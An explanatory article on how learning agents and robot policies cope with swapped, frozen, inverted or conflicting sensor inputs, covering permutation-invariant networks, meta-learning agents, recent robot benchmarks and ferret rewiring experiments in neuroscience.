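# Learning agents with crosswired or corrupted sensory inputs

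## What can go wrong between the world and an agent's inputs?

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions from sensor readings, using a rule it acquired through training. The software that steers a robot arm or a car can be such an agent. Training fixes what the agent treats each reading as representing, such as the angle of the elbow or the current view of the table. If a cable is later plugged into the wrong socket, dirt settles on a lens, or a video stream freezes, the readings no longer represent those things, but the agent keeps applying the same rule.

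A robot arm with a camera on its wrist is reaching for a bowl when the camera stream freezes, with the gripper still a hand's breadth away. The arm keeps moving, but its controller keeps receiving the last image, which is undistorted but out of date. The controller therefore keeps issuing the command that suited that image, even after the gripper has reached the bowl. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault with two current robot models. The commands matched those of a run without the fault almost exactly for about twenty steps before they diverged.

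### The loop between agent and world

The usual notation for this situation comes from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models how an agent makes decisions when it cannot see everything relevant. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it with slightly different letters. One step works as follows.

- The world is in a state *s*, which includes everything that matters to the task, whether or not a sensor can pick it up.
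- The sensors produce an observation *o*, with probability O(*o* | *s*). An observation usually has several channels, such as a camera image and a set of joint angles.
- The policy π(*a* | *o*) gives the probability of each action *a* when the observation is *o*.
- The action moves the world to a new state *s′*, with probability T(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the sensors produce the next observation from there.

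In reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the agent also receives a reward R(*s*, *a*) at each step, a number that scores its action, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward. The policy chooses actions based on observations, but the reward depends on the true state, so a robot arm earns nothing for closing its gripper where the bowl only appears to be.

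An agent and its world form a closed loop, in which each action changes what the agent senses next. Misreading a blurred photograph doesn't change which photograph a labelling program receives next, but a robot arm that misreads an image moves somewhere it would not otherwise have gone and makes its later observations from there.

Even sensors that work correctly may not reveal the full state of the world. In Murphy's example, an agent that sees a door could be in many places in a building, each requiring a different action. The ideal agent would keep a belief state, a probability for every possible state of the world, and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Computing this exactly is intractable for most problems, so practical agents rely on the current observation or on a learned summary of past ones. Even the ideal agent can become confident in the wrong state if its sensor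 model, O(*o* | *s*), is incorrect, because Bayes' rule depends on that model.

### Seven kinds of fault

A fault is a function F that sits between the sensors and the policy. The policy receives õ = F(*o*) and acts on that, while the world goes on responding to the real state and the real action. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, build the same component into a benchmark of more than sixty simulated control tasks, under the name "observation-disruptor". With *o*ᵢ for channel *i*, the main kinds look like this:

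| Fault | What the policy receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped channels | õ₁ = *o*₂ and õ₂ = *o*₁ | Two cables trade sockets, so the shoulder angle arrives as the elbow angle and the elbow angle as the shoulder angle. |
| Inverted sign | õᵢ = −*o*ᵢ | A tilt sensor sits back to front, and a lean to the left reads as a lean to the right. |
| Noise or blur | õᵢ = *o*ᵢ + random error; for blur, an average over neighbouring pixels | Dim light makes an image grainy, or vibration smears it. |
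| Missing channel | õᵢ = 0 | A worker's hand covers the lens and the image goes black. |
| Stale channel | õᵢ now = *o*ᵢ from *k* steps ago | A slow network delays the video. In a freeze, *k* grows by one at every step. |
| Moved sensor | the reading the sensor would give from another position | Somebody knocks the tripod. |
| Contradiction | õ₁ fits state *s*, õ₂ fits only some other state | The room camera shows an empty table while the wrist camera shows a bowl on it. |

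Swaps and inversions are both crosswiring, in which the signal is correct but reaches the wrong channel or carries the wrong label or sign. They destroy no information. Applying the same swap twice restores the original, so an agent that knew about the swap could undo it completely. But an agent can't recover an image from a black frame, so it has to rely on its other channels or on memory.

The table simplifies two cases. A knocked camera may show things that were hidden from its old view, so its new image is not strictly a function of the old one, and it is more exact to say that O(*o* | *s*) itself has changed. Contradiction is a relation between channels, and several of the other faults can cause it, such as one of two cameras freezing.

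Sensor specialists use finer categories. *Tureis* (2026), a system for smart homes, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it sending wrong data, such as spikes, readings stuck at one value, and drift (an error that grows over time). *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) instead uses "drift" for a constant offset and models gradual wear as attenuation, a factor that shrinks the signal from full strength to a quarter of it. Two papers that report tolerance of "drift" may therefore have tested different things. A stuck sensor can also report a fixed value unrelated to any earlier correct reading. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), a simulated arm's shoulder sensor reports −1.5 radians whatever the shoulder does.

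Robot benchmarks now cover many of the faults in the table. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) delays, freezes, blanks and corrupts the camera images of simulated robot arms. It also gives two cameras conflicting images of how many objects there are, whether the target exists, where it is, or what condition it is in. Another test replaces one camera's image with a copy of the other's, which is close to crosswiring, but true crosswiring would swap the two images.

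The fault an experiment produces can differ from the one intended. *Alpha* (2026) tests robot arms directed by a language model, and creates lag by giving the planner an old snapshot of the scene, with nominal delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. But the simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner queried the scene, so all three settings produced the same half-second delay, and comparing them would not show how harm grows with lag.

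### Broken sensors and changed worlds

In every row of the table, the world stays the same but the agent's observation of it is wrong. The world can also change while the sensors work perfectly, for example when the gripper wears and slips, or when somebody closes a drawer that the arm expects to find open. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls the first case a sensory anomaly and the second a semantic anomaly, and *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same division. The terms come from image classification, where *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates a change in how inputs look from a change in the categories they belong to. A control task has no categories, so Nasvytis and colleagues define a semantic anomaly as a change in how the environment works.

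Their experiments include two matched conditions. In one, they add noise to the observation after the world's state has updated. In the other, they add the same kind of noise to the state itself before the next update. For a program balancing a pole on a cart, this means that it receives the wrong angle for the pole in the first condition, while the noise tilts the pole itself in the second.

From the policy's side both are distribution shifts, that is, differences between the data it meets in use and the data it met in training. Let *d*(*s*) be how often the agent finds itself in state *s*. The frequency of an observation is then

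P(*o*) = Σₛ O(*o* | *s*) *d*(*s*)

where the sum runs over all states. A sensor fault changes O. A change in the world changes T, and through it *d*. Either one gives the policy a different P(*o*), and good results in training guarantee nothing about its behaviour there.

An agent often cannot tell from a single observation which of the two has happened. If the gripper appears five centimetres to the left of where it should be, somebody may have knocked the camera, or a joint may have slipped. The agent should discount the image in the first case and correct the arm's position in the second. Because the agent acts on its readings, wrong readings also produce wrong actions, which carry it into states it rarely or never visited in training, so *d* shifts as well. The agent may still be in an unfamiliar state when the sensor recovers.

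### Accidents and attacks

Most tests draw their faults at random. Gu and colleagues offer noise from a bell curve or a uniform range by default. They also offer an adversary that searches within a set distance of the true observation for the false one that hurts the agent most. The two are in a zero-sum game, since the adversary gains whatever the agent loses. In one version, the adversary is a large language model that receives the current state, the current reward and a description of the task, and outputs a fake state.

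A policy can handle thousands of small random errors and still fail on an error of the same size that an attacker searched for, so results from random faults do not carry over to attacks. The reverse inference is safer, since a policy that handles the worst error within a given distance of the correct input also handles random errors within that distance. But the distance is normally small, and a black frame or a pair of swapped joint angles can lie far outside it, so protection against subtle attacks is weak evidence of protection against hardware faults such as a loose cable.

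The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. If the fault occurs after the policy has stopped learning, repairing the sensor removes the cause of the problem. A fault during training can corrupt the reward as well as the observations, and it changes the policy itself, so its effects can remain after the sensor is repaired.

### Why some wrong inputs look normal

A check on a single image can easily catch static, because static produces pixel patterns that no training image contained. A frozen image passes the same check, because it is a real image that the camera produced a moment ago.

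Swapped joint angles look normal for a similar reason. Suppose the shoulder is at 0.3 radians and the elbow at 0.8. After a swap, the policy receives 0.8 and 0.3, which are both ordinary angles. If both joints move through the same range in the same way, each channel's distribution P(*o*ᵢ) stays the same indefinitely, including its average, spread and extremes. Only the relations change. A command to the elbow now changes the reading labelled "shoulder", and the angles no longer match the arm's posture in the camera image, so the joint distribution P(*o*₁, *o*₂, …) is different. A freeze breaks relations over time, because the picture stays still while the policy commands the arm to move. Detecting faults like these requires comparing channels with each other, with the past, or with the commands just sent.

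Nasvytis and colleagues found some experimental support for this. They took a task with noisy observations and made each error resemble the one before, without changing the noise's strength. The leading detector of 2024 predicted the world one step ahead and flagged an anomaly when the prediction failed. It scored 0.51 in the simplest setting, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and averaged 0.59 across three control tasks. The same detector had scored between 0.9 and 1.0 on severe disturbances to the pole-balancing task. A detector that examined ten steps at a time scored 0.83 to 0.89 in the simplest setting, which fits the idea that the evidence lay in relations over time. However, the one-step detector did well on a reaching task with one of the two noise patterns. The tests also did not include frozen or swapped inputs, which are related to correlated noise but not the same.

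### Two kinds of system in the later experiments

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs). As Kadam and Parsa (2026) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text on the web, and train it further to output robot actions. A VLA receives images from one or more cameras, an instruction in words, and usually proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints and gripper. It normally outputs a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Most VLAs learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, many of them from people steering robots remotely, so experimenters usually report the share of tasks completed instead of a reward.

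Most VLAs use only the current observation, so when an image freezes they have no earlier frame to compare it with. Kadam and Parsa give two reasons for this design: a long record of past images takes a lot of computing, and a policy that learns from one may come to depend on irrelevant coincidences in it. Producing actions in chunks reduces the build-up of small errors in normal operation, but it also lets one bad observation steer the arm for several steps. GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, produces sixteen actions at a time.

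A world model is a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses one called DreamerV3. At each step, DreamerV3 updates its memory using the previous memory, its previous summary of the scene and the last action. It then predicts the new summary from that memory alone. When the observation arrives, the model computes a second summary that takes the observation into account. The policy acts on this second summary and the memory. A large gap between the two summaries may point to a faulty sensor or to a real surprise in the world. The second summary also feeds into the next memory, so a bad observation can affect later predictions.

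World-action models predict future images and robot actions together, and many start from a network that generates video. Kadam and Parsa describe one such model, DreamZero, which replaces its predicted frames with real observations after every chunk to stop its errors from accumulating. This correction relies on the camera feed being correct. If the feed has frozen, it would overwrite a possibly accurate prediction with an out-of-date image.

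## What happens when an agent's inputs are swapped?

Swapping two inputs destroys no information, but it can still impair an agent. The harm depends on how the agent uses the two signals. Even a controller with only two inputs can recover, fail slowly or fail at once.

### A pendulum with crossed wires

Picture a pendulum standing upside down on a pivot, with a motor that can push it either way. The further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. For small leans the equation of motion is

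θ̈ = θ + u

where θ is the angle from upright, θ̈ is the angular acceleration and u is the motor's push. The units of time make gravity's coefficient equal to 1. For a pendulum one metre long with all its weight at the tip, one unit is about 0.32 seconds. The controller receives the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, and computes

u = −(k₁θ + k₂ω)

The gain k₁ sets how hard the motor pushes against a lean, and k₂ sets how strongly it brakes a movement. Putting the second equation into the first gives solutions of the form e^(st), where s is a root of

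s² + k₂s + (k₁ − 1) = 0

If a root has a positive real part, the lean grows exponentially. The pendulum returns to upright only if both roots have negative real parts, which requires k₁ > 1 (the push must be stronger than gravity) and k₂ > 0 (there must be some braking).

Swapping the two inputs makes the controller multiply the velocity by k₁ and the angle by k₂, which is equivalent to swapping the gains.

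| Gains | Inputs | Roots | What the pendulum does |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = 3, k₂ = 2 | correct | −1 ± i | returns to upright |
| k₁ = 3, k₂ = 2 | swapped | −0.38 and −2.62 | returns, but more slowly |
| k₁ = 3, k₂ = 2 | both signs inverted | +3.24 and −1.24 | falls fast |
| k₁ = 5, k₂ = 0.5 | correct | −0.25 ± 1.98i | sways and settles |
| k₁ = 5, k₂ = 0.5 | swapped | +0.098 and −5.10 | falls slowly |

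Gains of 3 and 2 are each large enough to work in the other's place, so swapping them only delays the recovery. With gains of 5 and 0.5, the swap leaves a gain of 0.5 against the lean, which is too weak to overcome gravity, and a gain of 5 against movement, which strongly brakes all motion. The pendulum therefore falls slowly. If it starts at rest with a lean of 1 degree, it leans only 1.8 degrees after two seconds and takes about seven and a half seconds to reach 10 degrees, so a short bench test could easily miss the failure.

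Inverting both signs turns every corrective push into a push in the direction of the fall. The same 1-degree lean then grows to 10 degrees in about a third of a second. With the motor off, the lean would take almost a second to grow that much, so the miswired controller is worse than no controller.

Crosswiring can therefore be harmless, cause problems that take time to appear, or ruin the agent's performance immediately, and an agent that works with one pair of channels swapped may fail with another.

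### Why an ordinary network fails

The pendulum's controller is a tiny neural network, with one unit and two weights. The first layer of a standard feed-forward network computes the same kind of sum many times over. Its unit number *j* outputs

hⱼ = σ(wⱼ₁o₁ + wⱼ₂o₂ + … + wⱼₙoₙ)

where σ is a fixed non-linear function. Training adjusts wⱼ₁ to suit whatever signal arrives in position 1, and nothing except its position identifies a signal to the network. If the elbow angle arrives in the shoulder's position, the network multiplies it by the shoulder's weights and passes the result on. Swapping two inputs has exactly the same effect as leaving the inputs alone and swapping two columns of the weight matrix. In effect the agent is running a different network, which nobody trained.

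One remedy would be to train the agent on shuffled inputs from the start, but the number of possible orders grows very quickly. Five inputs have 120 orders, and 28 have about 3 × 10²⁹. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, note that this approach relies on the network having enough capacity to memorise all the patterns. They instead designed an input layer whose output is the same for every order, even if the agent was trained on only one order.

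### A layer that ignores the order of its inputs

Tang and Ha wanted permutation invariance. A function *f* is permutation invariant if f(x[s]) = f(x) for every reordering *s* of the inputs *x*. A plain sum meets this definition, but it would blend the angle and the velocity into one useless number. Tang and Ha's layer, AttentionNeuron, takes many weighted sums and computes each weight from the signal itself.

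1. Each input o[i] goes into its own small network, called a sensory neuron. All the sensory neurons share the same learned weights, so none of them specialises in a particular signal before the episode begins.
2. Each sensory neuron computes a key, f_k(oₜ[i], aₜ₋₁), from its input and the agent's previous action. The key is a list of numbers that describes what kind of signal this is. The neuron also computes a value, f_v(oₜ[i]), which carries the reading.
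3. The layer compares every key with a fixed set of queries. How well a query matches a key determines the weight on that key's value.
4. Each output is the weighted sum of all the values for one query.

With the keys as the rows of a matrix K, the values as the rows of V and the queries as the rows of Q, the output at time *t* is

mₜ = σ( (QW_q)(KW_k)ᵀ / √d_q ) (VW_v)

Here W_q, W_k and W_v are projection matrices, d_q is the length of a projected query, and σ is a non-linear function (tanh for tasks without images and softmax for tasks with them). A standard policy network then turns mₜ into an action. In ordinary self-attention, the core mechanism of a transformer, the queries also come from the inputs, so reordering the inputs reorders the outputs. Keeping Q independent of the inputs prevents this.

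The formula becomes much simpler in their cart-pole task, where the values are the raw readings and W_v does nothing. Output number *j* is then

mⱼ = Σᵢ tanh(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d_q) o[i]

where qⱼ and kᵢ are a projected query and key. It has the same shape as the sum in an ordinary first layer, but the tanh term has replaced the stored weight wⱼᵢ. The weight now travels with the signal.

Tang and Ha demonstrate the invariance with three inputs. For one query *q*, the output is

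σ(qk₁)v₁ + σ(qk₂)v₂ + σ(qk₃)v₃

If the third input moves to the front, the layer computes σ(qk₃)v₃ + σ(qk₁)v₁ + σ(qk₂)v₂, which has the same terms in a different order. If the three weights are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.4, and the readings are 3, 1 and 2, the sum is 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.5 in either order. An ordinary network would keep its weights in place while the readings moved, and get 0.2 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.1. The same argument holds for any number of inputs. The layer can also accept more or fewer inputs than it had in training, since that only changes the number of terms.

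### How each unit identifies its signal

A layer that ignored the order of its inputs and did nothing else would be a bad controller. If it used only the current readings, it would give the same output when the arm's shoulder is at 0.3 radians and its elbow at 0.8 as when those angles are swapped, although the two postures may need different commands. The keys therefore have to identify which sensor each reading came from, as its position used to do.

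The agent identifies swapped inputs partly from their recent history. A position and a velocity follow different patterns over time, so a few steps can often distinguish them. In the tasks without images, f_k is an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of its past inputs. In the visual tasks, f_k uses the differences between four consecutive frames.

A legged robot's joint angles all have the same bounds and change in similar ways, so an input's history may not be enough to identify it. Each sensory neuron therefore also receives the previous action. If the agent has just sent a strong command to one knee, the reading that changes in response is probably that knee's. The agent can use such responses to work out the new wiring.

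One of Tang and Ha's agents drove a simulated racing car that jittered left and right even on straight road. They suspect the agent learned to steer constantly because this made successive frames differ more, which gave the sensory neurons a more informative signal. They stopped the jitter by averaging the layer's output over time.

### Scores with shuffled inputs

The simplest test is a hard version of cart-pole swing-up, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The agent receives five numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity. In Ant, a harder task, a simulated walking robot with eight joints has to move along a straight line as fast as it can, using 28 readings. The "ordinary" agents below are two-layer feed-forward networks.

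| Task | Agent | Inputs in order | Inputs shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | ordinary | 593 | 38 |
| Cart-pole | AttentionNeuron | 472 | 471 |
| Ant | ordinary | 2,700 | 232 |
| Ant | AttentionNeuron | – | 2,576 |

Starting conditions differ between episodes, so the cart-pole scores vary widely, with standard deviations above 400 for unshuffled inputs. But each average covers 1,000 episodes, so its standard error is about 14 points. The ordinary agent's advantage on unshuffled inputs is therefore real, and the AttentionNeuron agent's scores with and without shuffling are indistinguishable.

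The same cart-pole agent scored 461 when Tang and Ha added five channels of pure noise. An ordinary network was trained with ten inputs, five of them duplicates, and its score fell from 593 to 137 when noise replaced the duplicates. The comparison slightly favors the new layer because Tang and Ha halved its output by hand to allow for the additional terms in the sum.

They also cut the screen of the video game Pong into 196 square patches and shuffled them. They trained a new agent by behaviour cloning, in which it learned to copy the outputs of an ordinary agent that already played well. The new agent reached the perfect score of 21 on shuffled screens. Cloning would be convenient because it converts an existing agent, but it may need a bigger network. In Ant, a small cloned agent averaged 2,034, with very erratic results, and a larger one averaged 2,579.

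Tang and Ha's racing agent also coped better with unfamiliar backgrounds than an earlier agent called AttentionAgent, a benefit they had not planned. When they replaced the green grass around the track with each of four unfamiliar pictures, AttentionAgent's score fell from 901 to below zero every time, while their agent's fell from 801 to between 171 and 661. They suspect that the new layer had learned to discard irrelevant parts of the image.

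### When the wiring changes during an episode

The proof of invariance applies only when the input order stays the same throughout an episode. If the order changes partway through, each sensory neuron still holds a memory of its previous signal. Its key describes the old signal while its value carries the new one, so the layer applies the wrong weights until the memory reflects the new signal. Tang and Ha measured how much this hurts performance by reshuffling the inputs at regular intervals.

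| Steps between reshuffles | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| 50 | 163 | 2,319 | −20 | 772 |
| 100 | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| 200 | 318 | 2,493 | −2 | 774 |
| 500 | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| never | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

The table gives a rough idea of how long an agent takes to identify its wiring. An Ant episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so reshuffling every 25 steps means 39 changes in a full episode. Together they lower the score by 523 points, or about 13 each. The ant normally earns about 2.6 points per step, so each reshuffle loses it about five steps' worth of points. The same calculation for reshuffles every 200 steps gives eight steps, which is still quick for identifying 28 unlabelled signals.

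The agent appears to adapt far more slowly in cart-pole. Reshuffling every 500 steps changes the inputs only once in a full-length episode, yet it lowers the score by 65 points, the equivalent of nearly 140 steps. It seems unlikely that five signals take that much longer to identify than 28. The pole probably falls while the weights are wrong, and the agent then has to swing it up again. So the table measures the time needed to identify the wiring and repair the consequences, and in cart-pole the repair seems to take most of that time. When reshuffles come every 25 steps, the next one arrives before the agent has recovered from the last.

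The Pong agent loses almost every point when its inputs are reshuffled every 25 or 50 steps. This is unexpected because its keys depend on only four frames, so stale information should clear within a few steps. The racing agent also uses four frames, and it keeps most of its score. One possible reason is that even a brief error in Pong can lose a point, if the paddle is in the wrong place when the ball arrives. Another is that the agent learned by copying a competent player and may have seen few examples of recovering from a bad position. Tang and Ha didn't test either explanation.

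This suggests that a permutation-invariant layer would help a real machine handle a one-off mistake, such as a technician swapping two cables. A loose connector that keeps changing the wiring would be harder to handle, particularly in a task where a few bad steps have serious consequences.

### What the layer cannot fix

Even with unshuffled inputs, the protected cart-pole agent scores about 20% less than the ordinary one because, as Tang and Ha explain, it spends the first steps of every episode working out which signal is which. Training it took 14,000 rounds of 4,096 episodes each, or about 57 million episodes, over three days on 256 processors. Tang and Ha chose those settings to get a working agent in a reasonable time and did not try to minimise the amount of data used.

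Images must be split into patches of a suitable size. Patches of 6 × 6 pixels worked well and 4 × 4 worked to some extent, but single pixels failed. Smaller patches also produce more keys, so the attention matrix is larger and takes more compute.

The invariance covers only reordering. It does not extend to inverted signs, which the experiments did not test, although the pendulum case suggests that inversion can be more dangerous than reordering. The inputs must also share a format, because identical sensory neurons process them all. The layer can handle two swapped joint angles, but as designed it couldn't take a camera image in a slot meant for an angle.

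The outputs still have fixed positions. If somebody swaps the cables to two motors, the agent will still identify its readings but send those motors' commands to the wrong joints. Tang and Ha expected that an agent would need feedback on its actions, including reward, to learn a new order of outputs.

### Learning the new wiring from reward

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues built such an agent in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They started from meta-learning, which means training a system to learn. The standard design, which they call MetaRNN, is a recurrent network that receives each observation along with its previous action and reward. After training, its weights stay fixed and it learns by updating its memory.

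Each weight in a MetaRNN belongs to one position in the network, so training can produce shortcuts. Suppose the task is to choose between two slot machines, and the first pays far better in every training example. The network can learn to always choose the first machine and ignore the rewards. It then does badly if the machines are swapped, although training was meant to teach it to learn from rewards.

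SymLA replaces every weight of a network with a small recurrent network. These copies share parameters, but each has its own memory. Observations pass forward through the copies, previous actions pass backward, and every copy receives the reward. The memories start with random values, so no copy is initially specialised for a particular input or output. Swapping two inputs or two actions has the same effect as starting with different random memories, which experience then shapes to suit the new wiring.

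Kirsch and colleagues trained SymLA and MetaRNN on three small control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar) with observations and actions in their normal order, and the two did about equally well. When they shuffled both observations and actions, SymLA still performed well but MetaRNN failed. They also built a grid world in which a heart was worth +1 and a trap −1, then swapped the two rewards, which is equivalent to crossing the input channels for the two objects. MetaRNN kept collecting hearts and lost points, while SymLA learned which object to collect.

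SymLA had to work that out in the normal version too, where its rewards began near zero while MetaRNN went straight for the hearts. An agent that assumes nothing about its wiring needs time to discover what a conventional agent has built in. SymLA also needs more computation, up to 256 times as much as a MetaRNN if it has one small network for each of the MetaRNN's weights.

Later work used in-context reinforcement learning, in which a transformer adapts by reading the history of its own actions and their results, again with its weights fixed. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains the transformer on records of another program learning by trial and error, so that it improves in the same way on new tasks. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, tested this method on a grid with a hidden goal, where each of 50 actions was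 a different sequence of three moves. Shuffling the actions lowered its success rate. Adding shuffled action sets to the training data made the result slightly worse.

Headless-AD, the version by Sinii and colleagues, gives every action a random code and draws new codes at each training step. The transformer outputs a code, and the agent takes an action with a similar code. An action's position and code have no lasting meaning, so the transformer has to infer what each action does from the history. Headless-AD kept its success rate when the researchers shuffled the actions and when they introduced actions that were not in its training. It can represent only as many fully distinct actions as its codes have dimensions.

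*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) trained a transformer with a long memory to find its way through random mazes. In a "rewired" variant, each action was also randomly assigned a direction in every new maze. The agent performed nearly as well as in the normal mazes. Of three earlier meta-learning methods, only one made any progress in the smaller rewired maze, and it could not learn the larger one.

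Training on shuffled actions worked for AMAGO but not for Algorithm Distillation. Part of the reason may be that AMAGO's four directions can be ordered in only 24 ways, while Algorithm Distillation's 50 actions can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Another possible reason is that AMAGO learned directly from reward, while Algorithm Distillation copied recorded histories. No experiment has separated the two explanations. Under either one, an agent with only a few interchangeable channels might not need a special architecture.

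### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Direct successors to Tang and Ha's layer have focused on making it learn faster. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025) adds non-linear attention. *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics* (2026) keeps the original set-up, including cart-pole and Ant, but replaces the attention mechanism with one called Co⁴. When noise channels were added to cart-pole, the original attention still put substantial weight on the noise after 100 training episodes, while Co⁴ put almost none on it. These improvements are on the same small simulated tasks and do not show whether a permutation-invariant input layer would work in a large robot model.

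The closest work on large models deals with agents' outputs rather than their inputs. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot policies, three VLAs and two world-action models, keeping their weights fixed while changing how the simulated robot responded to commands. Joints weakened, commands arrived late, or a hidden load pulled the gripper down. The policies' average success rate under eleven such changes was 27.8%. The paper's method raised it to 62.9% without any reward signal.

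Like the knee example, RoboAda compares what the policy commanded with what moved. After each chunk of actions, a model trained on the unchanged robot takes the motion recorded by proprioception and estimates which commands would normally have produced it. If the robot moved half as far as it should have, the estimate is half the command sent. For each direction of movement, RoboAda weighs three hypotheses: that nothing has changed, that the response is *a* times the command plus a constant *b*, or that the response also depends on the robot's state, as when it picks up something heavy. It then adjusts the next commands to suit the most likely mixture. When Zhang and colleagues scaled every command by a constant, the fitted value of *a* came close to that constant within four to six chunks of sixteen actions. When nothing had changed, the success rate stayed within four percentage points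 of the original.

In its present form, RoboAda could not undo a swap, because it fits each direction of movement separately and cannot represent a command for one direction producing movement in another. The formula allows a lasting sign inversion (*a* = −1), but the synthetic robots used to prepare the method had gains between 0.25 and 1.6, and the tests did not include a lasting inversion.

It also relies on correct proprioception. If a faulty joint sensor reported half of the true movement, the estimate would again be half of the command, as if the motor had weakened. RoboAda would then scale up the commands to a healthy arm.

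## How do people and animals cope with rewired or conflicting senses?

A newborn ferret can cope when one sense's signals arrive where another's belong, which Tang and Ha's AttentionNeuron could not. If surgeons redirect signals from its eyes to the part of the brain that normally receives sound, the ferret grows up able to respond to light by that route. But a frog whose left and right eyes are swapped never learns to strike at a fly on the correct side, even though this seems a much milder fault.

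### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears pass through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to separate areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Visual signals go to the primary visual cortex (V1) and auditory signals to the primary auditory cortex (A1). Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT cut off the auditory thalamus of newborn ferrets from its normal inputs, and nerve fibres from the retina grew into it instead. The path from the auditory thalamus to A1 stayed as it was, so A1 received visual signals as it developed.

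Neurons in V1 respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. They form a map in which neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles, and in places the preferred angles are arranged around a central point like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found the same kind of map in the rewired A1 of four ferrets. Individual neurons were as selective for angle as those in V1, but the map was cruder, with larger patches of neurons with similar preferences and about 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in V1.

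The wiring inside the auditory cortex had also changed, although nobody had operated on it. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one spot, it labelled about twelve patches of connected cells in both rewired A1 and V1, but only about four in ordinary A1. The incoming signals had shaped the circuit but had not turned it into a copy of V1.

These findings don't show whether the ferret experiences a flash of light as a light or a sound. Sur's laboratory tested this by rewiring only half of the brain, according to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006). The researchers trained each ferret to go left when a light reached the normal half and right when it heard a sound. They then showed a light to the rewired half. If the ferrets had experienced this light as a sound, they should have gone right, but they went left.

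The rewired half still had some ordinary visual connections, which might have explained the result. The researchers therefore destroyed the visual thalamus on that side, and the ferret's responses to light hardly changed. Destroying the rewired A1 nearly eliminated the responses to light, while responses to sound survived, so the responses to light depended on the auditory cortex. Rewired ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, although less sharply than through the normal pathway.

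### The dispute over reorganisation

Neuroscientists often cite these ferrets as proof that one part of the cortex can take over the job of another. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, think this reads too much into them. They would call a change reorganisation only if it met three criteria:

1. The area receives a new input (or, in motor cortex, sends a new output).
2. It performs a new computation, one that the same area doesn't perform in a typical animal.
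3. The new input and computation matter to the animal's behaviour.

The ferrets meet the first criterion, though only because of surgery. The orientation map looks like a new computation, which would satisfy the second. Makin and Krakauer's objection concerns the third. The lesion test required the ferrets to detect a light, which an animal can do without using the orientation of edges. Makin and Krakauer think the auditory cortex was applying a generic computation, signal detection, to a new input. The original paper from Sur's laboratory had similarly proposed that the primary sensory areas perform much the same operations on whatever input they receive.

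Distinguishing stripes takes more than detecting a flash, so "signal detection" may understate what the animals did. But stripes of different widths can have the same orientation, so the test doesn't show that the animals used their new orientation map. Makin and Krakauer seem right that the link between the map and the behaviour is missing. They also point out that A1 and V1 have similar circuits to begin with, and that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual input had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

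The first criterion is less simple than it looks, because the auditory cortex may have received some visual input even before the surgery greatly increased it. Sharma and colleagues found no visual activity when they imaged A1 in two normal ferrets. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) used electrodes, which can pick up individual neurons, and found some in the ferret's auditory cortex that responded to light. Cross-wiring in the other direction can occur without surgery. In naturally blind mole rats, nerve fibres carrying sound can reach the visual part of the thalamus, according to *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* (2025).

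Makin and Krakauer extend their argument to injuries, where they think the brain usually strengthens connections it already had. One of their examples comes from mice, whose cortex has a small patch for each whisker. After a stroke destroyed one patch, some neurons in neighbouring patches that had already responded to its whisker began to respond more strongly, rather than neurons switching to that whisker from others. This happened only when the experimenters plucked out all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on the remaining one.

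Changes in the brains of blind people are harder to explain. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the three criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but they doubt that stronger versions of old inputs can explain everything that happens in the visual cortex of people blind from birth. In these people, the visual cortex responds more to meaningful words than to meaningless ones and more to complex sentences than to simple ones, and its activity during arithmetic varies with the difficulty of the problem. Xiao and colleagues don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation there. They use "reorganization" more loosely, to mean a change in when an area becomes active and which other areas it works with.

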